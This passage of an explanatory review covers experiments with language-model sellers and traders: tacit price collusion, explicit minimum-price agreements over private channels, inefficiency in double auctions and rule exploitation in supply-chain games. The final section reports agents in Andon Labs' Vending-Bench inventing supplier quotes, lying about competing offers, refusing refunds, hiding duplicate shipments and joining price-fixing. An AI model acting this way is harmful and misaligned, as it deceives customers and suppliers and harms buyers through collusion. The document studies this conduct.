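- The second version, P2, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average at the end, about halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs more than 1.92. When asked whether a lower price typically sells more, fresh agents of both kinds all answered yes, so the P2 wording did not supply knowledge that P1 agents lacked.

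A third version told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory should make undercutting more attractive. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as with P2, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

The result also appeared with a newer model. In February 2026, agents built on GPT-5.2 with the P1 wording charged 1.79 on average, with a median of 1.72. They earned 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly or a perfect cartel would have made.

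All these prices emerged within 300 periods and without any training on the market. Fish and colleagues argue that this removes a main barrier to using learning algorithms for pricing. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language-model seller prices well, using an auction game called Bazaar. In each round, one language-model merchant and three simple bots offer 24 customers a product and a price. The merchant doesn't know what the customers value, and half the customers change their preferences midway.

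The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976 over about 79 rounds, less than a third of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues also tested bandit algorithms as the merchant. These are simple learners that try options and increasingly favour those that have paid off. Thompson Sampling, the better of the two bandits, earned $1,426, and 12 of the 21 language-model configurations beat it. The language models had an advantage, because they saw each winning offer while the bandits learned only whether they had won. The bots follow fixed rules, so the game tests pricing skill and not collusion, but the results suggest that a firm could use a language model when a Q-learner would still be training.

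### Do the sellers fear a price war?

To find out why the agents keep their prices high, Fish and colleagues altered the agents' plans. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, emptied its insights file and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence the price, which could not be established from the notes in the Munich experiments. The effect is small, about 5% of the monopoly markup.

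The evidence on actual retaliation is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price responds to its rival's price in the previous period. If the rival cuts its price by ten cents, a P1 agent lowers its own by about one cent and a P2 agent by a fifth of a cent, and the reaction then fades. They regard this as consistent with reward and punishment. But under the demand formula, a seller that cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one period gains about 9% in profit, and a reaction as large as P1's would take back less than half of that gain. Retaliation that mild would not deter a seller that calculated correctly. However, the estimate averages over all price changes, so a large cut might provoke a sharper response.

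### Which differences between sellers lower the price

The sellers in most of these experiments were identical. Keppo and colleagues asked whether high prices survive when they are not. Their theory extends the patience formula to a rival that detects an undercut only with probability *ρ*:

*δ ≥ (undercutting − high price) / ((undercutting − high price) + ρ × (high price − retaliation))*

If each bookshop notices only half of the other's price cuts, the patience needed to keep the price at $10 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. High prices should therefore be harder to maintain if one seller is impatient or cannot see its rival's prices.

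The test used Calvano's market, with agents built on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt set each agent's patience, with a *δ* of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with a competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter. Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the demand formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. The table uses these values.

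| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one built on a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| One patient, one trained Q-learner | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
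| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Prices never settled with five sellers or with a Q-learner. In those cases, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the last period, which understates what buyers paid.

Both predictions held. When one seller could not see its rival, the premium fell by two thirds, consistent with the Munich finding that identical agents charge less when prices are hidden. Using a smaller model made almost no difference to the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

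The effect of extra sellers is less clear than Keppo and colleagues suggest. The premium falls to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five when it is measured against the competitive price for two sellers. If the competitive price is instead calculated for the actual number of sellers, four sellers charge about the same premium as two, and five still charge 15% above the competitive price. Three sellers charge 2.00, the monopoly price for three. Collusion does weaken in one respect, since larger groups have more to gain from high prices and the groups of four and five captured a smaller share of that gain.

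"Fragile" is also too favorable a description of the results with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31. Making one of them myopic lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one lowered it to 2.09. All three prices were higher than a perfect cartel would have charged. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, well below the price that earns the most in a single period. GPT-5-mini may have responded to the instruction about patience by pricing high or low, without calculating what either would earn. These results come from five runs per condition.

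### High prices without retaliation

Lee's experiment casts more doubt on whether foresight keeps the price up. Four sellers in Calvano's market were run by the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to the least reasoning it allows. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. On a profit scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, markets with four Claude agents scored 0.79, those with four Gemini agents 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek agents 0.24. GPT markets scored −0.15 because their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62 and drove buyers away.

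Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in all 220 of their cases, and Claude agents opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped adjusting them. When a rival undercut them after that, Gemini agents cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. A seller would have profited from undercutting. According to Lee, cutting from the monopoly price of 2.05 to 1.50 raises a seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if the other three sellers keep their prices unchanged.

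In four of the Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, the agents' opening price. Each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looks more like too little exploration, the fault that critics found in Q-learning, than like collusion.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude agents had a profit of 0.92, the highest of any combination, whereas a mix of one agent from each of the four models had a profit of 0.02 and a price of 1.41. In mixed markets, the followers also gained at the expense of the agent that kept the price up. DeepSeek agents charged six cents less than their Gemini rivals and earned more, much as P2 agents earned more than their P1 rivals in the Fish experiment. Many of the differences Lee found could be due to chance, and the four-model mix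 is the best-supported case of lower prices.

Prices have thus stayed high without an agreement in several models, as in the classical findings, but the classical cause has reappeared only in part. Prompting agents to be patient raises prices, as foresight did in pricebots, and so does text expressing worry about price wars. Yet Lee's Gemini and Claude agents kept their prices high even though they seldom retaliated. Theory would suggest making price cuts harder for rivals to detect, so that retaliation is less of a threat. But if prices are high only because the agents stopped adjusting them, buyers may benefit more from a rival that keeps experimenting, or from instructing the agents to keep experimenting.

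### When the sellers can write to each other

The agents described so far could communicate only through prices, but they could still tacitly divide up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms chose how much of two products to sell, and each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight seller agents with identical costs competed on price, each for its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel to talk, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Andon Labs has reported similar agreements in its business simulation Vending-Bench.

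Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but identical prices are weak evidence of it, much weaker than the written agreements. Sellers with the same cost would also charge the same price under perfect competition, and Anthropic does not report how high the prices were.

Classical pricebots could not make such an agreement. Kephart thought that explicit collusion "might require fairly sophisticated languages and protocols" and that the law might forbid it. Language models already have a sufficient language. Whether agents make an agreement matters legally because, as Lee points out, antitrust law generally requires one. A court can read messages about minimum prices as evidence, but the agents in the Fish experiment left only prices and private notes. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad,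 a US Justice Department official, who told firms in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

A firm could instruct its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But *Institutional AI* (2026), which tested three models, including GPT-5-mini, in the two-product market, found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion and that only an external enforcement system did. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that removes almost all their profit, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether firms had added it.

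## Efficiency in double auctions

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers name prices, whereas only sellers did in the pricing experiments. Most of the world's large stock and commodity exchanges are double auctions. Students, simple programs and even programs that bid at random captured almost all of the available surplus in laboratory versions. In 2026, two research groups tested language models in double auctions, and several of the models failed to capture a third or more of the surplus.

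### How a continuous double auction runs

A continuous double auction has no auctioneer, and traders can post bids and asks at any time. Usually a new bid must be higher than the best standing bid, and a new ask lower than the best standing ask, so the *spread* between the best bid and the best ask shrinks. A trade occurs when someone *crosses the spread* by accepting the best price on the other side.

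The earlier example had buyers with reservation prices of $10, $8 and $5, sellers with reservation prices of $4, $6 and $9, and a maximum surplus of $8. Any price between $6 and $8 is competitive, because two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell at that price. A market's *efficiency* is the surplus its traders obtain as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The bad match in that example yielded $5, so its efficiency is 5/8, or 62.5%. It can happen if the $9 seller opens with an ask of $9.50 and the $10 buyer accepts at once for fear of missing out. If the $8 buyer then traded with the $6 seller and the $5 buyer with the $4 seller, all six people would have traded, but the surplus would be $4 and the efficiency 50%.

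A market also loses surplus when a profitable trade never happens. Suppose the $10 buyer has bought from the $4 seller, but the $8 buyer refuses to bid more than $6.50, the $6 seller refuses to ask less than $7.50, and time runs out. The second pair loses the $2 they could have shared, and efficiency is 75%. If all the traders hold out this way, efficiency is zero.

The economist Vernon Smith tested this kind of market with students in experiments he published in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the UK government, describes his method. Each student received a reservation price and earned the difference between it and the price of their trade. A trading "day" lasted five to ten minutes, and then everyone started again with the same reservation prices. Although no student knew anyone else's reservation price,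 trade prices moved towards the competitive price from day to day. Human traders in such markets typically reach an efficiency close to 100% after one or two trading days.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much of this success was due to the traders' intelligence. They ran five markets with people and then replaced the people with programs that named random prices. One kind could name any price up to a fixed maximum. The other could not make a losing trade, because a buyer's bids stayed below its reservation price and a seller's asks stayed above. The markets of restricted programs were almost as efficient as the human ones, while those of unrestricted programs did badly.

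Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the double auction produce its efficiency, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats this conclusion and argues that rules should matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies.

The six-trader market shows why random bidding can work. The $5 buyer never bids more than $5, so it can trade only with the $4 seller, and only at a price between $4 and $5. The $9 seller can trade only with the $10 buyer. Traders who should stay out therefore seldom trade. If the programs keep bidding until no profitable trade is left, the worst possible result is the 50% outcome with three trades. Without the ban on losing trades, the $5 buyer might buy from the $9 seller, which would destroy $4 of value.

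Later work narrowed the finding. Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that it depends on the pattern of reservation prices. With other patterns, including some as ordinary as those in Smith's experiments, random traders' prices end up far from the competitive price. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the prices converge at all. In a typical period, the standard deviation of random traders' prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people.

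Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection concerns the ban on losing trades, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as one of the market's rules. A real exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it could not enforce this ban because it has no information about what the good is worth to her. Refusing a losing trade is a decision the trader makes, so Gode and Sunder had built some rational behaviour into the traders and then credited the market with the result.

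In the original model, the random traders keep drawing new prices, a feature known as resampling, so a trader soon replaces an unreasonable offer with a completely different one. It also never refuses a small profit in the hope of a bigger one. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, barring losing trades is no longer enough for efficiency without resampling.

*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that repeated double auctions lead towards a competitive equilibrium, but only if traders bid what the good is worth to them. The paper notes that real traders often bid less.

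### Programs that wait, and programs that beat people

Classical agents with better strategies also traded efficiently, at least when agents with different strategies traded together. Miller, Palmer and Rust report on tournaments, begun in 1990 at the Santa Fe Institute, in which researchers' programs traded with one another. Prices typically converged, and allocations were nearly 100% efficient.

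However, the winning program, Kaplan's Sniper, contributed almost nothing to this. It waited until the spread was small, an unusually good price appeared or time was nearly up, and then took the best offer. Foresight describes a market with the same rules as Smith's experiments, but in which every trader is a Sniper. Nobody posts a price, so nobody trades until just before the close, when there is a burst of trades at prices that don't converge.

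IBM researchers including Das, Hanson, Tesauro and Kephart were the first to let people and software agents trade in the same double auction, and published the results in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001). Each of the six experiments had equal numbers of people and agents, and all the agents in an experiment used the same strategy. In two experiments, this was Cliff's ZIP, which keeps a profit margin and adjusts it after watching other traders' orders. In the other four, the agents used recent orders to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, and chose the price with the highest expected profit. The researchers slowed the agents down so that people could trade with them.

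The agents' efficiency averaged 102.6% and the humans' 87.6%. Efficiency here is a group's profit as a percentage of what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the competitive price. A group can exceed 100% by buying below that price or selling above it, at the other group's expense. Prices in the mixed markets stayed away from the competitive price, although markets with only humans and markets with only agents had come close to perfect efficiency.

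De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, repeated the experiment with six people and six agents, who traded for ten rounds of three minutes. The agents won again, but how efficient the market was depended on their strategy:

| Agents' strategy | Agents' extra profit over humans | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP, two experiments | 5% and 11% | 99% and 98% |
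| GDX, two experiments | 36% and 35% | 92% and 94% |

GDX is a later version of IBM's strategy that weighs the profit from trading now against the profit it might make by waiting. It earned a larger share of the total profit, but that total was smaller. Although there were only four experiments, they suggest that even with classical agents, a trader can do better while the market as a whole is less efficient.

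The agents' advantage over people also has limits. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) confirmed the advantage in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, but in unbalanced markets, such as monopolies, people and slow ZIP agents did better than fast ZIP agents. When Foresight's reviewers released the traders' orders gradually instead of all at once, the agents were no longer clearly better than people.

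### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats Smith's basic 1962 experiment with language models. Eleven buyers have reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and so do eleven sellers. At the competitive price of $2.00, six trades take place. Five trades are enough to obtain the maximum surplus of $7.50, because the sixth buyer and seller both have a reservation price of $2.00 and gain nothing from trading.

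A round has up to 300 turns. On each turn, the program randomly picks a trader that hasn't traded yet and prompts it for a price. The trader sees its own reservation price, the best bid and ask, and the history of all orders. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit, but no advice on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. Each of three models played all 22 roles in ten runs of five rounds.

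In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance between trade prices and $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The study gives no efficiency figure for Smith's students.

| Traders | Trades per round | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 5 to 7 | 11.8% | 3.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
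| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, improved steadily, as people do, but its prices in round 5 were still about as widely spread as the students' prices in round 1. Efficiency in the GPT-5.4 markets averaged 53% over the five rounds and fell to 36% in round 4.

The GPT-5.4 markets stalled because the agents would not cross the spread. They improved on the best price one cent at a time and mostly waited to trade until the gap had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 orders, a third of the turns in a round. The researchers accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but they consider slowness a drawback in itself. Human traders who behaved this way would also have run out of time in Smith's experiments.

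Holding out explains only some of the losses in this experiment. In round 5, the GPT-5.4 mini markets averaged 6.2 trades, more than the competitive number, so some runs had at least seven. A seventh trade requires a buyer who values the good at less than $2.00 and a seller whose reservation price is above $2.00. These markets lost surplus because the wrong traders traded, as in the six-trader example with three trades. The Gemini 3.1 Pro result is harder to explain. Its agents were the most willing of the three to trade, crossing spreads of about $0.50 on average, yet they completed fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini.

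Buyers and sellers had mirror-image positions, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the model. The difference was large with GPT-5.4 mini. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements exceeded $0.25. Buyers crossed spreads of about $0.25, whereas sellers mostly waited for the spread to close. Sellers placed about three times as many orders as buyers, but a much smaller fraction of them led to a trade. The average price stayed above $2.00 in all five rounds, which favoured the sellers.

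Once one side had posted the opening offer, the first GPT-5.4 trader on the other side almost always began at its own reservation price, which would earn it no profit. A trader calculating how much to demand would be unlikely to do this and then haggle over single cents. The one-cent steps may therefore be a habit triggered by the prompt's wording rather than a considered strategy.

Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. Its agents wrote more about strategy and increments when making small improvements, and more about urgency and securing a deal when crossing the spread. This fits a trade-off between profit and completing a trade, although such text may not reflect what drives the decision.

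The replication of Smith's experiment also complicates the evidence on collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded more when they could write to each other, and also when they were under pressure to make a profit. The replication produced high prices and one-cent price cuts, which researchers have read as signs of collusion in such markets, even though its agents could communicate only through their orders.

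### When traders know one another's reservation prices

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what the traders know in a single-round double auction, rather than a continuous one. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price, which they cannot revise. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest bid with the next lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

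Each of ten models played all six roles in the same 30 markets. In one condition, each trader knew its own reservation price and the ranking of the buyers and of the sellers, but not the other traders' reservation prices. In another, it also knew everyone's exact reservation price. The table gives the efficiency for five of the models.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact reservation prices |
|---|---|---|
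| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Efficiency fell for nine of the ten models when the traders learned the exact numbers. The auction matched buyers and sellers well, but some profitable pairs failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. Erdogan and colleagues calculated that efficiency would have been above 99% for every model in both conditions if every profitable pair had traded.

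Invented bids in the six-trader market illustrate this. If the traders know only the rankings, the $10 and $8 buyers might bid $8 and $7, and the $4 and $6 sellers might ask $5 and $6.50. Both pairs trade, and efficiency is 100%. If the exact values and costs are public, the $10 buyer sees that one seller would accept $4 and might bid $6, while the $4 seller sees that one buyer would pay $10 and might ask $8. If the other two traders reason the same way, nobody trades. With exact information, sellers of every model set their asks further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

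Exact information could in principle have made the task easy, but the traders still had to guess the same price without talking. If all the traders who ought to trade named $7, both trades would happen and no one could gain by naming a different price. The same is true of $6.50 and $7.50, and buyers prefer the low end of the range while sellers prefer the high end.

This may be why the losses were concentrated in markets where buyers and sellers had the largest gains to divide. Erdogan and colleagues sorted the markets by the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost in the least valuable profitable trade. When the gap was 35 to 50, on a scale from 0 to 100, exact information lowered efficiency for nine models and left Claude Sonnet 5 unchanged. When the gap was only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with exact information than without it, because the numbers left little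 room for disagreement about the price.

Each side still has a reason to want to know everyone's reservation prices. In a smaller test with four models, sellers got a larger share of the gains from trade when only they knew these prices, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. When both sides knew them, the total gains fell for the GPT models and Grok.

### Where efficiency stayed high

The high efficiency found in the classical studies therefore did reappear in some conditions. With rankings only, all five models in the table captured more than 93% of the surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 97%, compared with 58 to 83% in the replication of Smith's experiment, so a general inability to trade can't explain its poor result in the replication. The two markets differ in size, information and format, and no one has yet varied these one at a time. One possible reason for the gap is that a trader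 with a single sealed bid cannot wait for a better offer. Continuous trading let the random programs repeatedly replace bad prices, but it also lets an agent that wants more profit keep delaying.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the exception among the ten models, supports the idea that holding out lowers efficiency. Its markets were more efficient with exact information, and it was the only model whose buyers did not bid further below their values. But when Erdogan and colleagues put it in markets with other models, exact information lowered efficiency in all six pairings of four models, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. A moderate trader evidently can't prevent the loss when its partners hold out.

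The sealed auction also directly tests Gode and Sunder's conclusion. Its rules banned losing trades by rejecting any bid above the buyer's value and any ask below the seller's cost, but efficiency still fell to 62% with Grok 4.7. The ban could not prevent this because no rule in either 2026 study makes traders accept a profitable trade. Classical agents could fail for the same reason, as the market full of Snipers shows, and holding out can also prevent a deal between two agents.

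Experience helped Smith's students, who traded for several days with the same reservation prices and could correct a greedy opening. Erdogan and colleagues' agents had only one attempt at the sealed auction, and all the models ran at low reasoning effort. Repeating the auction would show whether Claude Opus 5.5 lowers its demands after a round without a trade. GPT-5.4 had five rounds in the continuous market, and its efficiency rose and fell without settling.

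An exchange for such agents could try to make holding out less rewarding. It could keep reservation prices private and publish only rankings, which worked well for most of the ten models. It could also require larger price steps. If every improvement had to be at least five cents, the traders would close a gap of $1 in 20 orders instead of 100. Neither study tested larger steps, and agents that don't want to cross the spread might respond by not posting a price.

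## Agents that exploit the rules of a market

Traders sometimes respond to a market's rules in ways its designers did not foresee. The best-documented case among classical agents comes from the second game of the Trading Agent Competition, a simulated supply chain first run in 2003. Its rules made parts cheapest on the first day, and in one semi-final heat the agents bought so many that all six lost money.

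Language-model agents now run simulated shops, where they buy stock, set prices and write to suppliers, customers and competitors. Some of them lie about prices and refuse refunds, which TAC agents could not do.

### Half-price parts on day 0

In the supply chain game, six agents act as companies that assemble personal computers over 220 simulated days. They buy processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers and compete to sell the finished PCs. Agents are scored only on profit, and leftover parts are worth nothing at the end.

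The suppliers are simple programs that set prices by a formula. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, a University of Michigan team that included Wellman, explain it in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*:

*price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / (500 × days until delivery))*

A supplier normally makes 500 units of a part per day, so 500 × days is its total output before the delivery date. Free capacity is the share of that output it hasn't promised to anyone.

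Suppose a hard disk has a base price of $100 and an agent wants it in 100 days, by which time the supplier can make 50,000. On day 0, the first day, all of that capacity is free and the disk costs $100 × (1 − 0.5) = $50. It costs $75 once agents have ordered 25,000 disks, and $95 once they have ordered 45,000. The price can't fall below $50, because free capacity can't exceed total capacity.

A PC's base price was the sum of its parts' base prices, and the most a customer would pay was between 75% and 125% of that. An agent that bought its parts on day 0 for 50% of their base price could therefore sell to any customer at a profit, unless there was a glut. An agent that paid the full base price later would have to turn many customers away.

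### Why the agents ordered for the whole game

Each supplier based its price on the orders it already had, so the first agent in line paid $50 a disk whether it wanted 80 disks or 8,000. Agents that waited paid more, and the price rose with the amount their rivals had ordered. Suppliers also picked at random whose request to consider next, which rewarded agents for asking for a lot at once.

TacTex, from the University of Texas, started the rush in June 2003 by requesting 8,000 units of every part from every supplier in its first qualifying game. By mid-July, all nine agents ranked above Michigan's entry, Deep Maize, were buying heavily on day 0, though nobody discussed it on the competition's message boards.

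The agents bought these parts before they knew how many PCs customers would want. Customer requests started anywhere from 80 to 320 a day and then drifted up or down. When demand was low, the agents had already paid for too many parts and could only use them up by cutting their PC prices.

Estelle and colleagues later used simulations to measure the damage, with one version of Deep Maize that bought heavily on day 0 and another that treated that day like any other. Each additional heavy buyer reduced the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average. Yet with four heavy buyers and two ordinary ones, no agent could gain by switching to the other version. In another equilibrium, where all six agents chose at random with the same odds, they bought heavily 82% of the time and lost an average of $9.59 million each. The IBM pricebots faced a similar dilemma.

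### The blocking order

Deep Maize's programmers had built it to adjust to demand as the game went on, so a game decided on day 0 suited it badly. For the second semi-final, they made it ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each part by day 30. That is 170 days of production, so no supplier could deliver the order in time.

Under the rules, a supplier that could not fill a request made up to two counter-offers. In this case, the supplier offered Deep Maize as many units as it could deliver by day 30, at most 14,000, and the full 85,000 by about day 172. It reserved the capacity until Deep Maize replied the next day, and agents later in line got no useful offer. Deep Maize accepted the small batch at the low day-0 price and declined the rest.

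The organisers had foreseen this kind of order and tried to discourage it by having suppliers give lower priority to agents that declined offers. The Michigan team placed such an order anyway, reasoning that priority would matter less after day 0. Midway through the first game, someone wrote in the chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?"

In the heat with Deep Maize, agents ordered an average of 27,377 units of each part from each supplier on day 0 and made $7.02 million each. Agents in the other heat ordered 70,744 units, nearly two thirds of what a supplier could make in the whole game, and lost $17.51 million each. Different agents played in the two heats, and the difference in profit across all the semi-final and final games was only marginally significant.

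The simulations give stronger evidence. Adding a blocking agent turned an expected loss of $9.59 million into a profit of $5.9 to $7.0 million. However, blocking lowered profits in the tournament games with the highest demand, where large early orders would have been profitable. The simulated customers probably also paid more for their PCs once there was no glut.

### Storage charges and the 2004 redesign

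Participants came to regard the pricing formula as a design flaw. For 2004 the organisers revised it, divided the customer market into segments and charged agents for storing parts. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that agents still ordered heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. Even so, day-0 orders in games without blocking were 14% higher than in 2003.

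Kiekintveld and colleagues ran 2,670 simulated games over six months to find out whether any charge would have been high enough. Higher charges did reduce day-0 orders, but the researchers estimated that at 100% a year, the average charge in the tournament, self-interested agents would still commit between a third and a half of all supplier capacity on day 0. The trend suggested that a charge of 320% would bring this below roughly a fifth, but in simulations at that charge, agents still committed about a third of capacity and almost always lost money.

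One likely reason is that agents pay for storage only after delivery. An agent can order parts on day 0 for delivery months later, and Deep Maize spread its day-0 orders over different delivery dates. The storage charge therefore penalised holding parts more than ordering them early.

The revised formula made small early batches expensive, which ruled out Deep Maize's 2003 tactic, but blocking also returned in a different form. FreeAgent, the 2004 winner, bought most of its processors on day 0 like everyone else, because processors make up about half the cost of a PC's parts, and placed blocking orders only for the cheaper parts. It later paid 88% of the base price for those parts, while the third-placed agent paid 61%. Deep Maize couldn't get enough matching parts, finished with about 12,000 unused processors per game and lost an average of $5.12 million. Three other agents had a backup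 plan and ordered again the next day, and two of them came second and third.

This sequence could recur in other automated markets. A designer simplifies part of the market, and the simple rule makes one move far too profitable. Here the simplified suppliers didn't question an order for 170 days of output from a company that couldn't use it, although a human sales manager would have. Once a few traders use such a move, the others do worse by abstaining, so individual restraint can't solve the problem. Someone has to change the rule, and traders then look for weaknesses in the new one.

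People found the weaknesses in both years. The programmers read the rules, studied the logs of earlier games and rewrote their agents. A language-model agent could in principle do all of this by itself while it trades.

### Buying and selling in Market-Bench

Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, put language models in a game with the same two stages, procurement and sales. Twenty agents, each built on a different model, start with 22,500 units of money. In each of six rounds, they bid for eight types of item, with minimum prices from 50 to 2,000, and winners pay what they bid. Demand roughly equals supply.

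Each agent then sets its retail prices and writes a slogan of up to 25 words. A program compares the slogan with hidden descriptions of the customers, who may care most about thrift, ethics, hype or quality. The better the match, the more likely a customer is to see that seller. The customer buys from the cheapest seller it sees.

On average over ten runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 26,104, together more than half of what all 20 agents earned. The top four agents, which also included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned 73% of the total. Fourteen agents earned less than 4,000 each.

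Zheng and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the auctions. Profit correlated at 0.88 with the share of demand an agent could serve from its stock, but only at 0.16 with how well its slogans matched the customers. Agents that won stock early also had more money for later auctions. One model never submitted a valid bid and earned nothing.

An example bid by Gemini 2.5 Pro looks rather like day-0 procurement. In the first round, it bid 22,545, slightly more than its whole budget, for more than half the supply of three of the cheaper items, at one unit above the minimum price. It would have had to correct the overspend in the second round of bidding. But Market-Bench has no formula that gives a discount to whoever orders first. The leading agents won by bidding competently, and their rivals did not have to copy a ruinous strategy to keep up. Only one of the 20 agents lost money, and it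 lost 58.

The gains may be less concentrated with newer models, since several of the tested models date from 2024 and some of the failures were basic. Zheng and colleagues also tested only one market configuration.

### A year with a vending machine

Agents have much more freedom in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs. In the original version (Petersson, 2025), the main problem was incompetence. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" it rarely recovered from.

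In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

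The table draws on three of Andon Labs' detailed posts about how the agents behave: *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The February row comes from a summary on the unofficial site Claude World, and the refund figure for July comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

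| Results from 2026 | Model | Suppliers and customers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented quotes, avoided refunds | Recruited all three rivals |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Took part, less often than earlier models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Lied about a competing quote | Only model to propose it in five games |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, paid $8.54 in refunds over six games | Proposed or joined it in all six games |
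| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories, refused refunds | Considered it about 30 times, never took part |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | Invented a quote, kept goods it had not paid for | None |
| September | Grok 4.7 | Invented quotes, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds | None |

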